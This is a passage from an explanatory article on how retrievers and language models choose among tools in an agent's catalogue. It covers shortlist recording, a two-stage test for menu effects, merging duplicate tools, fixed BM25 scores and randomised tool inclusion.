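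Several explanations fit the data equally well, which economists call an identification problem. Freer and Nosratabadi point out that when the choices are consistent, the filter could even be the only source of that consistency.

If we know that the shortlist always holds at least two tools, we can rule out that explanation and, assuming the model has a fixed ranking, infer some of its preferences. If the agent calls X from a catalogue of X, Y and Z, the model must prefer X to at least one of the others. If the agent also calls Y when only Y and Z are available, the model prefers Y to Z. It must then prefer X to Z as well, either directly or because it prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

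A developer can avoid most of this inference by recording the shortlists, which is much easier than finding out what a shopper considered. In Anthropic's system, the response lists the tools that each search returned, and the developer has to add the tools that are always loaded and those found earlier in the conversation. The record should also include the order of the list, since order can affect the choice. The record shows what the model could choose from, but not how seriously it considered each tool.

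### A test that separates the two stages

A developer can do part of the test without the language model by running saved search queries against the old and new catalogues and comparing the shortlists. If a shortlist changes although the new tool isn't on it, the retriever has a menu effect. A deterministic retriever adds no random variation to this comparison.

The full test also involves the model:

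1. Choose requests that several tools could serve, and run each request many times with the original catalogue.
2. Add a tool that the model never calls for these requests and whose output no other tool uses. Run the requests again.
3. Record the query, the shortlist in order and the tool called in every run.
4. Sort the changes in the calls by what happened to the shortlist.

| Shortlist after the addition | Likely cause if the calls change |
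|---|---|
| Same tools, same order | Run-to-run variation |
| Same tools, different order | Position bias in the model, triggered by the retriever |
| The usual choice has dropped off | The retriever |
| The usual choice is still there, but the model now calls another tool from the old list | A menu effect or position bias in the model |
| The usual choice is still there, but the model calls a tool that wasn't on the old list | The retriever, which gave the model a new option |

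When the shortlist is identical, the model normally reads the same prompt as before, so only chance can change its choice. These cases are a check on the test. If the calls change more often than they do between repeated runs on one catalogue, something else in the prompt must have changed, such as a summary of the available tools.

Chance variation can be large. When Xu and colleagues repeated some of their runs, the results disagreed 12.1 per cent of the time. Suppose the shortlist changes for 50 requests and the call changes for 18 of them. If repeated runs on an unchanged catalogue give different calls for 12 per cent of those 50 requests, about 6 of the 18 changes are probably due to chance. The repeats should use the same 50 requests, because a model is likely to be less stable when several tools suit a request equally well.

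Counting changed calls also understates small shifts. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of calls that tool i gets before and after the addition. One run from before and one from after differ with probability 1 − Σ pᵢqᵢ. Two runs from before differ with probability 1 − Σ pᵢ², and two from after with probability 1 − Σ qᵢ². Subtracting the average of the last two from the first leaves:

excess = ½ × Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

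If the split between two tools changes from 60:40 to 50:50, the excess is only 1 percentage point, although 10 per cent of the calls have moved. A full switch from one tool to the other gives an excess of 100 points. To find small menu effects, researchers should compare each tool's share of calls directly.

No published study seems to have run this test on tools. The closest is *ToolBottleneckBench*, where each larger catalogue contains the smaller one and the retriever stays fixed. It records separately whether the required tools were available and whether the model selected them. But it scores success, which can stay the same when an agent switches between two suitable tools. Babu and Iyer record the visible tools and the selected tool at every step, with catalogues of three sizes. Their data may allow a partial version of the test, though runs of a task with many steps are hard to compare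 fairly after the first different call.

Xu and colleagues also show why the record should include how each run ended. Their grader classed 849 failures as not selecting the right tool, but in all of them the agent had made no tool call, usually because its response had hit the output limit.

### Merging duplicates

The direct answer to crowding is to have fewer equivalent tools. Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *ToolScope*, describe a way to merge them automatically:

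1. An embedding model finds pairs of tools with a cosine similarity above 0.82.
2. GPT-4o judges whether the two tools in each pair do the same job.
3. The system links the pairs that pass and treats each connected group as one tool, represented by the member with the shortest name.
4. GPT-4o checks each group and splits it if some members don't belong.
5. GPT-4o writes a new definition to cover the whole group.

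The fourth step is necessary because the links can form chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one group, even if A and C do different things. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the check raised the share of requests with exactly the right tools by up to 3 percentage points on each of three benchmarks.

Merging and checking together raised that share by about 22 points on the benchmark Seal-Tools, 7 on UltraTool and 5 on BFCL. It is unclear how much of this is real improvement, because Liu and colleagues also changed the correct answers to match the merged tools. An agent that picked an equivalent tool was marked wrong in the original catalogue, but couldn't make that mistake after merging. More merging also didn't always bring a larger gain. Seal-Tools shrank by only 2.1 per cent, or about 86 of its 4,076 tools, while UltraTool shrank by 25.3 per cent. A fair comparison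 would also accept any equivalent tool in the original catalogue. The study didn't test consistency.

Merging restores consistency only if the system repeats it whenever the catalogue changes, but repeating it can cause menu effects of its own. A new tool that resembles members of two groups can join them into one, and a clone with a shorter name can become its group's representative. Either change gives the group a new definition, which the retriever may rank differently.

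Merging can also hide a choice instead of removing it. If one entry stands for three weather services, some rule still has to determine which of them runs. Always choosing the one with the shortest name would be consistent, but it would have nothing to do with price or reliability.

Developers who control the code can merge the tools as well as their descriptions. *El Agente Forjador* (2026) describes a system that writes its own tools for quantum chemistry. The system combined six overlapping tools into three, for instance by making solvent treatment an optional setting. It deletes the originals only after a separate agent has checked the new versions. Most catalogues contain other companies' services, which developers can't merge this way.

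Removing near-copies at search time helped only partly in the tests by Yeon and colleagues. They report an upper limit, at 95 per cent confidence, on how often the agent chose a suitable tool in all ten rounds. A retriever that removes duplicates raised this limit from 20 to 45 per cent when the added tools were near-copies, but only from 20 to 22 per cent when they were unsuitable tools with persuasive descriptions. Putting a suitable tool on every shortlist raised it more in the second case, but only to 43 per cent. The model often picked an unsuitable tool even when a suitable one was on the shortlist, and no change to the retriever's ranking would prevent that. The tests used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so the failures are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

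### Fixed scores and thresholds

A developer can prevent the BM25 reversal by calculating the word counts and average length once, from a reference collection of tools, and keeping them fixed. Each score then depends only on the request and the tool being scored, as it does with embeddings.

But fixed counts go out of date. If "email" was rare in the reference collection and is now common, the retriever will give it too much weight. The developer can update the counts on set dates and compare the shortlists before and after. Reversals can still occur, but only on those dates, so the developer knows when to look for them. Anthropic's interface lets developers replace the built-in search with their own, so they could use fixed counts there too.

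Fixed counts don't prevent crowding or make rank fusion consistent. A hybrid retriever could instead put each of its two kinds of score on a fixed scale and add them. Similarly, a listwise reranker could score each tool separately, though separate yes/no questions made Jev less accurate.

If scores are fixed, a threshold removes crowding altogether, but it makes the list's length unpredictable and excludes tools that score just below it. One compromise is to combine a threshold with a generous limit on length and record how often the list reaches that limit. If this happens for 1 per cent of requests, crowding can affect only those requests.

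### Leaving tools out at random

Recorded shortlists show which tools the model could choose from, but comparing them can be misleading. A retriever shows a tool mainly for requests that suit it, so the model's choices on those requests may not be typical. Randomised inclusion avoids this problem by dropping each tool from the shortlist with a small probability, say 5 per cent, independently of the request and of the other tools. The developer can then compare requests where a tool was present with similar ones where it was randomly removed.

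This also makes the model of random attention from the previous section easier to apply. That model assumes the draws are independent, which is implausible for an ordinary retriever but true by design if the system makes the random draws itself. If the language model's ranking is fixed, the developer can then infer it from which tools are called more often when another is missing.

The method measures inconsistency but does not reduce it, and it makes some results worse. With five tools on the list and a 5 per cent chance of dropping each, about 23 per cent of requests lose at least one tool, and 5 per cent lose the best one. A developer could limit the random drops to a small sample of requests and to tools that only look things up. Tasks that need several tools are poor candidates because losing one can make the whole task fail.
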